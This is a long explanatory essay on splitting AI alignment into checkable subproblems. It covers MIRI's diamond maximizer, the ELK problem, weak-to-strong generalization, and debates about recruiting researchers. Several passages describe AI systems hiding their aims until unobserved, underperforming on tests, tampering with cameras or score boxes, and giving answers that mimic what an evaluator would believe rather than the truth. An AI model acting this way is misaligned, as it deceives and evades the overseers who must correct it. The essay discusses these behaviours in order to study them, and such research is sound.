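# Breaking AI Alignment into Concrete Subproblems: What It Gains and What It Costs

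## Why is it hard to hand someone a small piece of the alignment problem?

AI alignment means making an AI system reliably try to do what its designers or users intend. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) dates the phrase to around 2016, when a small group of researchers used it for the risks of very advanced future systems. It now also covers everyday work on chatbots, such as getting them to follow instructions or stop inventing facts.

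Many people who think the alignment problem is serious would like to divide it, as scientists and engineers divide other large problems, into pieces small enough for one person to work on alone and answer in a year. That requires someone to be able to tell whether the answer is right, which is often the hard part in alignment.

### What researchers can and cannot measure

Making an AI system more capable is the easier case. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the usual loop. Researchers train a model (the program at the core of an AI system), score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a thousand mathematics questions with an answer key. If the score rises, the last change probably helped.

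The matching signal for alignment would be whether a model, once released, takes harmful actions that nobody intended. If the failure is a chatbot making up a reference, the company can release the model, watch for the problem, and fix it. But if a system can do serious damage, observing the failure means letting a disaster happen. Researchers therefore work on proxies, which are measurable things that stand in for what they care about. For example, a score on an honesty test might stand in for honesty when the stakes are high. Bowkis and colleagues list several proxies: tests of behaviour, readings taken from inside the model, deliberate attempts to provoke bad conduct (red teaming), and trials of a technique on weaker, safer models. Someone must then judge how much a good result on the proxy implies about the real system, without a known correct answer to check that judgement against.

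Proxies in alignment have a further weakness that a mathematics test does not. Jha and colleagues reason that a system cleverer than its overseers, with aims they would reject, has an incentive to hide those aims until nobody can interfere. Whether real systems will behave like this is disputed. But if they might, good behaviour during a test is weaker evidence than it looks, because a system hiding its aims would also behave well.

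Some researchers think this picture is too gloomy. *No, alignment isn’t solved*, a 2026 Transformer article, quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. He says "we can fail at it many times and still be OK", since models have improved smoothly and no single new one is likely to gain a decisive advantage. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, also expects to improve safeguards model by model, but he adds that the field is still working "on easy mode" while its models are not really superhuman. Neither view contradicts Bowkis and colleagues about present systems. The disagreement is over how long people will be able to survive the errors, and so how long trial and error will work.

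Even on the optimistic view, alignment research still differs from capabilities research in how its results are checked. A reader commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, argued that capabilities work is ultimately tested against plain facts, such as revenue or the output of chips and electricity, while alignment work can be judged only by humans, whose judgement may be faulty.

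### What makes a piece small enough to check

A problem is concrete if a neutral third party, given its statement and a proposed solution, could consistently tell whether the solution works. "Prove that every even number above two is the sum of two primes" is concrete, although mathematicians have failed to prove it for centuries. "Explain well why neural networks work" is not, because two fair-minded referees could disagree about "well". Concreteness only means that solutions can be checked consistently, so a concrete problem may still be impossible or useless.

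A subproblem is a part of a larger problem, meant to be worked on separately. Detecting when a model conceals something it knows is a subproblem of alignment, and one can study it without asking how to train a model that conceals nothing. As worded, it is not yet concrete, because it doesn't specify what would count as detection. A toy problem is a deliberately simplified version of a problem, studied for what it shows about the real one. Transformer gives the example of "model organisms", a term borrowed from biology, where researchers study organisms such as fruit flies. In alignment, researchers set up an artificial situation in which a real model misbehaves, then try out remedies where they can measure success and failure. Toy problems tend to be easy to make concrete, but it is uncertain how far their results apply to the real problem.

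Everyday research tasks divide in the same way. Bowkis and colleagues, following Leike, place them on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as writing the code for an experiment, has clear success criteria, and experts reliably agree on whether someone has met them. Success at a fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, is a matter of judgement, and reasonable experts may differ. Most projects mix the two. In automated red teaming, running the attacks is fairly crisp, but a person or program also has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to interpret an ambiguous transcript. Those decisions affect whether the experiment shows anything.

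The history of image recognition suggests that fuzziness is not what keeps alignment from having ready-made subproblems. Recognising the objects in a photograph is a fuzzy task on the definition Bowkis and colleagues use, because nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus. But people can see at a glance whether there is a bus in it, and their agreement could be used in place of a definition. Researchers could therefore ask people to label a large number of photographs, keep some back as a shared test set, and count how often a program's labels matched. A newcomer could then try an idea and report a score that rivals elsewhere could check, without needing a theory of vision or anyone's permission.

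This route is closed, or at least much narrower, for the judgements that matter most in alignment. Bowkis and colleagues call a fuzzy task hard to supervise when human judgement of the result is systematically flawed. "Do these forty experiments justify trusting the next model?" looks like such a task. No one can label a thousand examples of it, because no one knows the correct labels. The paper compares this to the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists supposed light must travel through. Experts broadly and wrongly agreed that it existed, until the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's work of 1905 made them give it up. That mistake did little harm, but Bowkis and colleagues fear that an equally confident mistake about an AI system would lead to its release before anybody ran the experiment that exposed the error.

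### Puzzles and paradigms

Alignment researchers often describe their field as pre-paradigmatic, a term that goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). A paradigm, in the broad sense, is a field's shared view of what its problems are and what counts as solving one. Kuhn also used the word more narrowly, for a particular achievement that later scientists take as their model, such as Newton's *Principia*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, a paradigm in this narrow sense suggests new puzzles, suggests ways of attacking them, and sets the standard for judging a proposed answer. To hand a stranger a piece of a research problem, you need much the same things, namely the piece itself, a place to start, and a way to judge the result.

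Kuhn called research done under a paradigm "normal science" and compared it to solving puzzles. In his strict sense, a puzzle must have an assured solution, so that failure reflects on the solver. A handful of pieces drawn at random from two mixed jigsaw sets may have no solution, in which case it doesn't test skill. A puzzle must also have rules. A child who arranges jigsaw pieces into a pretty picture hasn't solved the jigsaw, even if the picture is better than the one on the box.

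His example from astronomy shows what such rules do. For much of the eighteenth century, scientists tried to derive the observed motion of the moon from Newton's laws and failed. Some of them proposed changing the law of gravitation at short distances. For Kuhn this would have meant defining a new puzzle, and would have left the old one unsolved. The profession kept to the rules, and in 1750 one of its members found out how to apply the laws as they stood. In the years before that, one could have given the problem to a gifted outsider who had never met an astronomer, and the astronomers would have known a solution when they saw one. This is more than the third-party test asks for, since the test promises that people will recognise an answer but not that an answer exists. (Kuhn also noted that a paradigm can cut scientists off from important problems that do not fit the puzzle form.)

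Research works differently before a field has its first paradigm. Kuhn wrote that before Newton, each author on optics felt forced to build the field anew from its foundations, and that the resulting books argued with rival schools as much as they studied light. Early electrical research was similar. One group of experimenters took attraction as fundamental and attributed repulsion to some kind of mechanical rebound. A second took attraction and repulsion to be equally basic, and a third thought of electricity as a fluid running through conductors. Almost none of the early accounts mention that chaff drawn to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again, because their writers took the bounce for a mechanical effect. Explaining it would have been an excellent subproblem, but hardly anyone was in a position to pose it.

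Electricians reached agreement when Benjamin Franklin's theory accounted for nearly all of the known effects. Its most persuasive success was explaining the Leyden jar, a device that members of the fluid school had come upon while trying to bottle the electrical fluid. After that, Kuhn says, electricians could take their foundations for granted and move on to more concrete problems. In his account, agreement comes before most of the concrete problems, which is a difficulty for anyone hoping to use such problems to advance a young field. But the jar came out of one school's narrow project, before there was any consensus.

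### What alignment researchers disagree about

Unlike researchers in a mature field, alignment researchers argue about what the problem is as well as how to solve it. Jha and colleagues begin by remarking that alignment is a relation, so anyone who uses the word needs to say what is to be aligned and with what. They find three common answers.

Researchers who care about what the paper calls task reliability want a system's measurable behaviour to match its developers' intentions, so they consider a chatbot that makes things up misaligned. Others, concerned with social judiciousness, judge a deployed system in its social setting by some outside moral standard. They would call a recommender system misaligned if it left its users addicted or polarised, even if it maximised clicks exactly as its makers wished. Those concerned with takeover avoidance ask what a future, highly capable system would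 be optimising for, and whether that would lead it to take control away from people. Researchers commonly define alignment by the intentions of designers or users, which leaves out much of what worries the second group.

These differences affect which subproblems are worth handing out, because people can agree that a problem has been solved and still disagree about whether solving it helped. Suppose someone sets the concrete task of halving a model's false statements on a fixed list of questions. The first camp would count success as progress by definition, and many in the second would welcome it because it should reduce misinformation. Jha and colleagues point out that people worried about takeover may object unless other safeguards come with it, because a model that better understands facts and its own situation may be better at deceiving its overseers or deliberately underperforming on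 tests. The paper leaves it to future experiments to test whether cutting false statements measurably strengthens those abilities.

Researchers in "AI ethics" and "AI safety" also mostly cite their own side, according to Roytburg and Miller's 2025 citation study, which Jha and colleagues discuss. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda meant for the whole field, proposes a standard vocabulary, partly because "alignment" can mean alignment with a single user or with the values of society.

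People whose main concern is very capable future systems also disagree about what kind of problem alignment is. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a forum essay, calls it a solvable machine-learning problem that researchers can "do real science on" as models advance. Another forum essay, *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake*, compares hoping for a solution to waiting for a single paper that settles geopolitical stability. One reader replied that alignment might be solvable in principle, but gave a 70% chance that it is more than a machine-learning problem because it contains philosophical questions. Shared test sets are the obvious tool if the first essay is right, but if alignment is more like keeping the peace, it may not make sense to call any piece of it "solved".

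Lists of subproblems exist. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* counts 24 research agendas related to the difficulty of specifying human values, and 6 related to corrigibility, meaning a system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. But it labels its list of problems "noncanonical" and describes them as core challenges in one view of the field, so Kuhn would have recognised it as the problem list of a school.

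"Pre-paradigmatic" can also mislead if readers take it to mean that nobody in the field can check anything. Carlsmith distinguishes research that people judge mainly by whether some number went up from research they judge like ordinary science, by looking at what experiments show. He thinks a good deal of empirical alignment work is of the second kind, and that people have a fairly good record of judging it. He worries more about conceptual research, which humans can check only by thinking about it. The label therefore fits the field as a whole better than it fits some of its parts, since a group can have its own well-formed puzzles while outsiders doubt that the puzzles matter.

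Before starting on a piece of the alignment problem, a newcomer has to decide whose account of the whole problem to believe, and learning even one account properly takes up the time of people who already hold it. *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of posts written partly from experience in academia, argues for a different approach partly because such pre-paradigmatic research does not scale well to large numbers of researchers. Concrete problems could avoid this difficulty, since a person can work on one without first settling what alignment is.

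People disagree about whether breaking alignment into concrete subproblems helps, for three reasons. Supporters expect well-defined problems to attract capable people who would otherwise stay away, while doubters question whether those people's work will help. People also disagree about how much it distorts research to judge progress by scores, prizes or publishable results. The third dispute is whether solving all the pieces would give us good grounds for trusting a system more capable than the people overseeing it.

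## How is a broad danger turned into a problem that can be solved and checked?

Researchers can't let a very capable AI system do serious damage in order to study it, so they have to find a simpler problem that can be worked on now, one that keeps part of the difficulty and drops the rest. If they drop the wrong part, people can solve the simpler problem without making progress on the original danger.

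Alignment researchers have simplified the problem in three ways. Some assume unlimited computing power and ask what they still couldn't do. Others describe a simple hypothetical scenario and look for a method that would work in it even in the worst case. A third group finds a present-day situation with a structure similar to the problem's and measures it.

### Removing a practical limit

In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had three researchers working on the theory of alignment. In a blog post that year, it explained that it chose its problems by asking what it would be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler".

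Its example is a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and to some robotic factories and laboratories. The problem is to write a program that makes as much diamond as possible, using carbon from any source. Diamond here means carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms.

The example removes two real difficulties. It assumes that computing power is not scarce, and it replaces human values, which are complicated and hard to write down, with a simple goal. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, an entry in an online reference work, points out that if the problem is still very hard, the complexity of human values cannot be the only thing that makes alignment difficult.

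To show what remains, MIRI compares the diamond problem with one that unlimited computing power would solve. In that problem, an indestructible box displays a picture and questions about it, then prints a score for your answers. A brute-force program could treat every computer program up to some length as a guess about how the box works. It would discard the guesses that don't fit what the box has done so far, give more weight to the simpler ones that are left, and choose the answers they predict will score highest. This would be extremely slow, but somebody could write the program today.

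The box has to be indestructible because the brute-force program takes no account of how a score is produced. If the program could damage the box, its best plan would very likely be to open the box and alter it to always print the top score.

When the goal is to make diamond, no box prints a score. A supervisor could press a reward button whenever the machine seemed to be making diamond, but then the machine would be trying to get button presses, and MIRI doubts that a much less intelligent supervisor could always steer it that way. The program therefore has to look inside its own predictions and estimate how much diamond each possible future contains. The guesses in the brute-force method don't allow this, because each one predicts sensor readings and has no part labelled "carbon atom". Even if a programmer found the right part and labelled it by hand, the machine might later improve its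 physics and start describing matter as protons, neutrons and electrons, and the label would no longer refer to anything.

The remaining problem, which a bigger computer wouldn't help solve, is how to build a model of the world that a goal can keep referring to even as the model changes.

MIRI's precedent for working this way is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued in an essay that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, must be a hoax. He was right about the hoax, but part of his reasoning was that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before and chess moves do not. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon explained how to program a computer to play perfect chess, given enough computing power. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion, came more than four decades later. It relied on the same basic ideas,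 such as a tree of possible moves, though it never searched every line of play. MIRI thought that someone who knew only what Poe knew was not ready to write a practical chess program, and that alignment researchers in 2015 were still in Poe's position.

Nobody could run a solution, so someone would have to write the program out and other people would have to read it and find the argument for it convincing. That is easy enough for chess, since the rules define a win and a reader can see that a search through every line of play will find one if it exists. For diamond, a referee would need an argument that whatever the machine counts as diamond will go on being diamond, and no one has settled what such an argument must show. MIRI more or less concedes this when it says that before we have a formal understanding of a problem, we can't be quite sure what the problem is. Although the diamond example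 has an exact goal, finding an equally exact standard for a solution is a good part of the work.

Readers of the post objected that assuming unlimited computing power might lead researchers to focus on the wrong problem. An ideal reasoner with infinite resources has a single true model of the world, built up from the smallest particles, so it makes sense to ask what happens to "carbon" when the particles change. A real system would never have enough computing power for such a model, so it would keep several, some coarse and some fine, and switch between them as needed. The problem would then be how to keep the coarse idea of carbon matched to the right pattern in the finer models. The reader who raised this expected that ordinary AI developers would have to solve that problem anyway.

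Another reader, an enthusiast for neural networks, thought the search for exact foundations was out of date. He said the best computer graphics systems are collections of approximations that people judge by trying them. MIRI replied that builders of the rule-based "expert systems" of the 1970s could have said the same about their ad hoc rules, until Judea Pearl and others worked out a proper theory of reasoning with probabilities. The reader answered that this theory displaced expert systems in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks finally replaced them nearly everywhere.

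Later events have supported the reader's view on this point more than MIRI's. Developers have built very capable systems without the theory that MIRI thought was missing. But they only partly understand how the networks they trained work, so nobody can yet reliably identify where such a network represents the diamond.

### Looking for a method that no counterexample defeats

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) also begins with a diamond, but this one already exists and someone wants to steal it. The report came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small theoretical research group, and people usually call the problem ELK.

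The diamond sits in a vault whose sensors and machinery are too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI system operates them. The system's predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system uses the predictor to search through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage would look good to people.

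Tampering with the camera can also produce good footage, and so can replacing the diamond with a convincing fake. People would see a diamond on its pedestal in the predicted video and approve. But the predictor could hardly have predicted that video correctly unless its calculations somehow took account of the tampering. This information is the latent knowledge. The task is to train an extra part of the model, called the reporter, to use the predictor's latent knowledge to honestly answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Christiano and colleagues consider only cases where nobody would dispute whether the model "knows" something, and they don't try to define the word.

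Another option is to install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible, but a capable enough system might fool those too, and the researchers would rather not depend on an arms race with their own AI.

This scene keeps one difficulty from the broad danger, which is that the overseers use their own judgement to train a system that has information they lack. It leaves out most of what alignment theorists usually discuss, including the complexity of human values and what it means for a machine to be an agent. The questions are about plain facts, such as where a diamond is.

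Researchers approach the problem as a game between a "builder" and a "breaker", and the same person can play both. The builder proposes a way of training the reporter. The breaker describes a possible world in which that training could produce a reporter that lies. The builder can then argue that the breaker's scenario is incoherent, or abandon the proposal and make a new one.

The breaker's story can be unlikely, as long as it is free of contradictions and physically possible. It must also describe a clear failure, which means that the model understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer, and has the information to know that the answer is wrong. Christiano and colleagues hold training methods to this strict standard because they worry that a method which works on AI systems of about human ability may stop working soon afterwards, with little warning. They also find this approach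 quick, since they can test many training methods on paper in the time it would take to try one on a real model.

In the opening round, the builder suggests training the reporter only on situations that people fully understand. For example, a weak AI might operate the vault, so that any tampering is obvious. The builder hopes that a reporter that learns to answer easy questions truthfully will keep doing so on hard ones.

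The breaker replies with a simple picture of how the predictor and the people think. Suppose that each uses a Bayes net, which is a network of variables joined by probabilities. The predictor's network might contain the voltage on a certain wire, while the human one contains "there is a robber in the room". Training could then produce either of two reporters:

- The **direct translator** takes what the predictor has concluded and puts it into human terms. If the diamond has gone, it says so.
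- The **human simulator** takes the predicted video, works out what a person watching it would believe, and says that.

In the training examples the person watching is always right, so the two reporters give identical answers and get identical scores. Nothing in the data favours the honest one. Later the vault's AI finds a trick that would fool a human viewer, and the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. (If the people had made mistakes when labelling the examples, training would have preferred the human simulator, because it would have copied the mistakes.)

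The builder now needs examples where a viewer would be wrong but somebody knows the truth. So a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the other people watching, and labels the footage herself. Suppose the camera software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of, and the operator uses number 9. A viewer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody touched the camera. The operator has labeled the footage as tampered with, so a reporter that copies the viewer scores worse than the direct translator, which defeats the earlier counterexample.

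But the breaker has another counterexample, in which the reporter imitates a viewer who is far more thorough than any real one and checks for all hundred flaws. That reporter would match the operator's labels except where even the predictor had missed the trick, and there the direct translator would be wrong too, so the training data again could not distinguish the two. If the vault's AI then used a fact about transistors that no human knows to corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look innocent, the thorough viewer would not know this was possible, and the reporter would report that all is well.

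The builder's second loss is more informative than the first. In the first round, the reporter was limited by what an ordinary viewer would notice, and now it is limited by what humans understand at all. Christiano and colleagues then try using AI assistants to improve people's understanding, and penalising reporters that are too complex or use too much computing time. They find a counterexample each time, although they think some of the penalties are promising ingredients. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later held a contest for new ideas, and its *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to favour reporters whose answers vary more. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a random number to pick one of the stories that fit the footage.

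The builder wins if people try hard to find a counterexample and can't, at which point the method is ready for experiments. A referee can check that a particular counterexample works, but not that none exists. Cryptographers similarly come to trust a new cipher after attempts to break it fail. In 2021 Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that the problem could be solved in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

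Since then, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have turned the human simulator from a story into a theorem. Let Y be the fact someone asks about, such as whether a piece of code contains a bug. In their terms, the honest answer is the value of Y that is most probable given what the AI observes and believes:

honest answer = the y that maximises P_AI(Y = y | what the AI observes)

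The developers can't reward that directly, because they see neither Y nor the AI's beliefs. They can only reward answers that match the best guess of whoever, or whatever, is doing the evaluating:

rewarded answer = the y that maximises P(Y = y | what the evaluator observes)

An evaluator may be right every time during training but make mistakes in other situations, such as when judging code with very subtle bugs. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in this case, a training method that does not distinguish between agents that do equally well in training may produce one that simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training, and the AI can learn to predict them, every agent that performs as well as possible simulates the evaluator.

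The main theorem shows that this may happen, but not how likely it is. It doesn't rule out methods that look inside the model and choose between agents by something other than their behaviour, which Christiano and colleagues had already thought necessary. The proof also simplifies the problem by assuming that the AI and people divide the world into the same variables, whereas Christiano and colleagues suspected that much of the difficulty lay in the mismatch between the AI's variables and people's. MIRI's question about where the carbon atoms are raises a similar problem.

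### Building a measurable stand-in

Neither diamond problem produces a score. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI wanted a problem that would. Developers there shaped chatbots largely by having people rate the answers, which works while the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. It is much less clear what happens when a system writes a million lines of code that no rater can follow.

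The team couldn't experiment on a superhuman system, so they used a small, weak AI model in place of the human supervisor and a larger, stronger one in place of the superhuman system. The less able party still did the teaching.

The example below shows how this works on a task of yes-or-no questions with known answers. The percentages are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

1. Train the small model on questions with the correct answers. On new questions it gets 60% right, which is the weak performance.
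2. Have the small model answer a fresh batch of questions, and train the large model on those answers, mistakes included. This large model is the student, and it gets 70% right.
3. Train another copy of the large model on the correct answers, to see what it can do with a perfect teacher. It gets 80% right, which is the ceiling.

The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

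In the example, the score is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 10 / 20 = 0.5, so weak teaching has recovered half of the gap. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1. A student that did worse than its teacher, at 55% for example, would score −0.25.

Burns and colleagues reason that a student can do better than its weak teacher because the student is a large model that has already learned the subject well from the enormous amount of text it was trained on. The teacher then only has to bring out what the student has already learned. The student might instead learn to copy the teacher, errors included, since that is what it is being trained to do.

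PGR can mislead because it is a share of the gap between the weak model's accuracy and the ceiling. If the weak model gets 78% and the ceiling is 80%, a change of one percentage point in the student's accuracy moves PGR by 0.5. A perfect PGR of 1 would mean only that a better teacher couldn't have improved the student. In the worked example, that student would still get one question in five wrong.

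In the real experiments, a teacher at about the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019, supervised GPT-4 on a range of language tasks. Plain training typically recovered about half of the gap. This rose to nearly 80% when the team also rewarded the student during training for being confident in its own answers, so that it could disagree with the teacher. No method worked well on every task, and results were much poorer on the one closest to real alignment work, predicting which of a chatbot's answers people would prefer. The team recovered only about 30–40% there, even after making two further improvements and breaking the rules of the experiment in one of them by using the correct answers to decide when to stop training.

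Of the three simplifications, this one best fits the definition of a concrete problem. Anyone with two models and a set of questions can compute a PGR, and any two people will get the same number from the same data. The work is also cheap, because it needs neither the newest models nor human raters. Other researchers adopted the same three steps and the same score, as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes. In theoretical work, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on how well a student can do and traces them mainly to the quality of the weak model and to what the training rewards. One practical consequence is that a student trained for too long starts to fit its teacher's errors.

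Burns and colleagues are open about where the comparison breaks down. They call the breaks "disanalogies" and discuss two at length.

One difference between the experiments and the future case is how easily the student can imitate its supervisor. A future system will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because it will have read so much of what they have written, so it could easily copy its human supervisors' mistakes. The large models in the experiments had no such practice at predicting small models, which makes the human simulator problem artificially easy to avoid. Some of the results even suggest that larger students are worse at imitating the teacher's errors.

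The other concerns the student's training data. Simple science questions like those in the tests very probably appeared in GPT-4's training text in some form, written by people who knew the answers. Nobody will have written superhuman knowledge into a future model's training text, so that knowledge may be harder to bring out. The team began to check this with images. They used AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, to supervise a newer model that had learned from unlabeled pictures, and the student still did much better than its teacher.

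They also say that small models may make different kinds of mistakes from people, and that future systems may learn in ways today's do not. Their tasks mostly involved choosing between answers, whereas real systems write essays and programs. The team also had the correct answers throughout and checked against them many times while developing their methods, although they set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks to guard against fooling themselves. To find out how much the differences matter, they suggest, for example, having third-grade children supervise the strongest current models and seeing whether the results look similar.

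### Putting the difficulty back

One way to check a simplification is to ask whether a solution would still work once the dropped difficulty was put back. MIRI's post gives an example of how this check could fail. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used a program that imitates evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of its designs didn't use the capacitors a human engineer would have used. Instead, it used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. The design would have been useless on another board with no computer in the room. MIRI adds that tests on a simulated board wouldn't have revealed this if the simulation contained only the features the researchers thought relevant. They would have left out radio waves without realizing it, so they wouldn't have known to put them back.

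The diamond problem knowingly leaves out limits on computing power and human values. Once computing power is limited again, the program itself is useless because it would never finish. MIRI expected this and hoped that the ideas would remain useful, as Shannon's did, but nobody can know that in advance. The exercise is better at showing that something is missing than at supplying it, because people who can't say how to do something with unlimited computing power can't say how to do it with less. As MIRI told one of its critics, the extra power can always be left unused. Bringing human values back in would leave a new problem, since a solution would tell us how to make a goal refer to things in the world, but not which goal to choose.

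ELK should do better, because the demand for a method that works in the worst case is meant to preserve the hardest part of the problem. A method that met this demand would keep working as models became more capable. Real models are messier than the Bayes nets, however, and Christiano and colleagues think the mess would, if anything, make honesty harder to achieve. They also say they can't tell whether the mismatch between human and machine concepts is 50% or 5% of the remaining problem. As with the diamond, a negative result in the simplified setting is more likely to hold for the real problem than a positive one would be. Friedl and colleagues assumed that people and machine share their concepts, which makes the task easier, so it is hard to see how dropping the assumption would rescue the methods that their theorem rules out. Without shared concepts, it might even be unclear what counts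 as an honest answer to a question about something that has no counterpart in the machine's picture of the world.

The weak-to-strong setup is the only one of the three where researchers can restore some of the difficulty and measure the effect. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes AI agents that looked for ways to raise the PGR of a small pair of models. Their best method reached 0.97 on the chat tasks where they developed it and 0.94 on mathematics, but only 0.47 on coding. Anthropic then tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, using its real training system, and found no statistically significant improvement. The trial tested a single method with a fairly simple way of scoring, and Anthropic thinks these limits may explain the result. Still, the trial restored only the difficulties that are easy to restore, which are model size and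 realistic training.

Nobody has yet added the hard part back to the problem, a student that knows more than any human and can predict exactly what its supervisors will believe. PGR could not be calculated in that case, because the formula needs a ceiling that comes from training on correct answers, which by assumption nobody would have. Researchers would have to base their trust in a method on its results on easier problems. Burns and colleagues accept that a good benchmark score alone would not justify that trust, and say that people would also need to understand when and why the method works.

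## Do concrete problems bring in researchers who can help?

A research problem that anyone can check is of little use unless capable researchers work on it. Many people who want to break alignment into pieces expect the pieces to attract such researchers. PabloAMC (2022) made this argument in *The role of academia in AI Safety*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good. PabloAMC wrote that vagueness "may be holding back extraordinary researchers" who already believe the problem is important.

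### The case for recruiting with subproblems

At the time, a lot of alignment research was done outside universities, at small nonprofits such as MIRI or by individuals living on grants. PabloAMC was glad that donors funded this work but wanted it to become the exception, because solving alignment would probably require the tools of machine learning and therefore people who had spent years mastering them.

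A professor who studies how neural networks learn can't do much with the instruction to make advanced AI safe. Given a precise question about how networks learn, she can judge whether her methods apply, how long an attempt would take, and whether a student could manage it. PabloAMC thought the field's main shortage might be experienced people who can train others. Well-defined subproblems would let senior academics take on students without first working through the confusion about alignment as a whole.

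Publishing was the other half of the plan. PabloAMC conceded that universities are slow and bureaucratic and that peer review is often poor, but thought that writing papers forces people to produce definite solutions to definite problems and gives them quick feedback. That seems right for feedback on whether an experiment supports its conclusion, but a referee is less likely to know whether the conclusion would make any future system safer.

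A similar doubt applies to mentoring. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, another forum post, lists senior researchers among academia's big advantages, but one reader replied that they "won't necessarily have useful things to say about how to do safety research". A defined subproblem partly resolves this because the supervisor only needs to know the subject in which the problem is stated, though somebody else then has to choose the problem.

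Jaime Sevilla, who went on to direct the research institute Epoch AI, proposed this division of labour in a comment on PabloAMC's post. He thought people already worried about alignment were better at stating the right problem and giving out grants, while academics were better at solving well-defined problems. He wanted the first group to produce research agendas, benchmarks and problem statements, creating "the ImageNet Challenge of AI Alignment" and leaving its AlexNet to academics. The ImageNet Challenge was an annual contest in labelling photographs. AlexNet, a neural network built by three researchers at the University of Toronto, won it in 2012 by such a wide margin that most of the field soon switched to neural networks.

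The history doesn't fit the plan perfectly. Academics made both ImageNet and AlexNet, so the people who set the problem and the people who solved it belonged to the same profession. Sevilla added that experiments help sharpen a problem, so the group writing the problems can't leave all the experiments to others.

A list of the kind he wanted already existed. Within an hour of the post, the machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks replied with a link to *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 paper that he and three colleagues had written for other machine-learning researchers. He recommended it for its concrete research directions and several dozen project ideas, but warned that some directions were much less concrete than others. Honesty and "proxy gaming", in which a system raises its score without doing what the score is meant to measure, were easier to start work on than "value clarification",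 which is closer to moral philosophy. Newcomers would probably crowd into the easier problems. Although the paper was written to bring people in, Hendrycks called it dense for newcomers and was preparing a course to go with it.

Another commenter, Chris Leong, worried that if recruiters stopped mentioning existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad), they might attract academics who would work on some other problem. PabloAMC replied that warning people that everyone could die puts them on the defensive, and that it is easier to persuade them by describing the good they could do.

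The organisers of a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, did some of both. Their announcement, *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, offered $100,000 in prizes for papers on topics such as robustness, which means designing systems that can withstand an adversary. Half of the money was for the best papers, and half was for authors who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk. The organisers seem not to have expected authors to make this connection without encouragement.

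### A few deep thinkers or many competent ones

In the same discussion of PabloAMC's post, Simon Skade doubted that adding machine-learning researchers would solve the problem. He expected future systems to be quite different from current ones, and thought alignment needed breakthroughs more than small advances. He thought a few people as good as Paul Christiano, who led the work on ELK, would help more than many who were very good but less exceptional.

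Lukas Gloor also argued that the few people able to make breakthroughs in a young field find problems like alignment fascinating, and that most of those with the right background would already be working on it. In his view, they don't need anybody to simplify the problem, and if they look at a simplified version, they start thinking about the harder one because it is more interesting. He concluded that the academics left to recruit, who might help if somebody told them what to do, are people who "don't invent entire fields on their own".

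PabloAMC agreed that exceptional researchers matter, but thought that universities had some of them too, and that even they make breakthroughs only after understanding a problem in detail. On this view, a clear problem helps exceptional researchers as well as ordinary ones. PabloAMC also believed that the field had a greater shortage of concrete ideas than of people, and that it lacked a good way to spot talent, which academic records might help with. Gloor thought that experts could judge candidates well enough with interviews and work tests, but few people had the expertise to run them, and those people were very busy.

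Gloor's view is hard to test because he treats not working on alignment as a sign that someone is not the right sort of person for it. That leaves little room for a brilliant mathematician who has never met the problem in a form she could use. Skade's example also makes the two kinds of researcher look more alike. Skade wanted more people like Christiano, who had just turned a broad worry into a problem with rules that strangers could attempt.

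Gloor agreed that original thinkers should, if they could, write questions that other academics could start on immediately. He said this would be "immensely valuable if it works", but he suspected it wouldn't work, because he thought it was hard to simplify a problem usefully in a field without a paradigm.

### Whether the researchers need to be in universities

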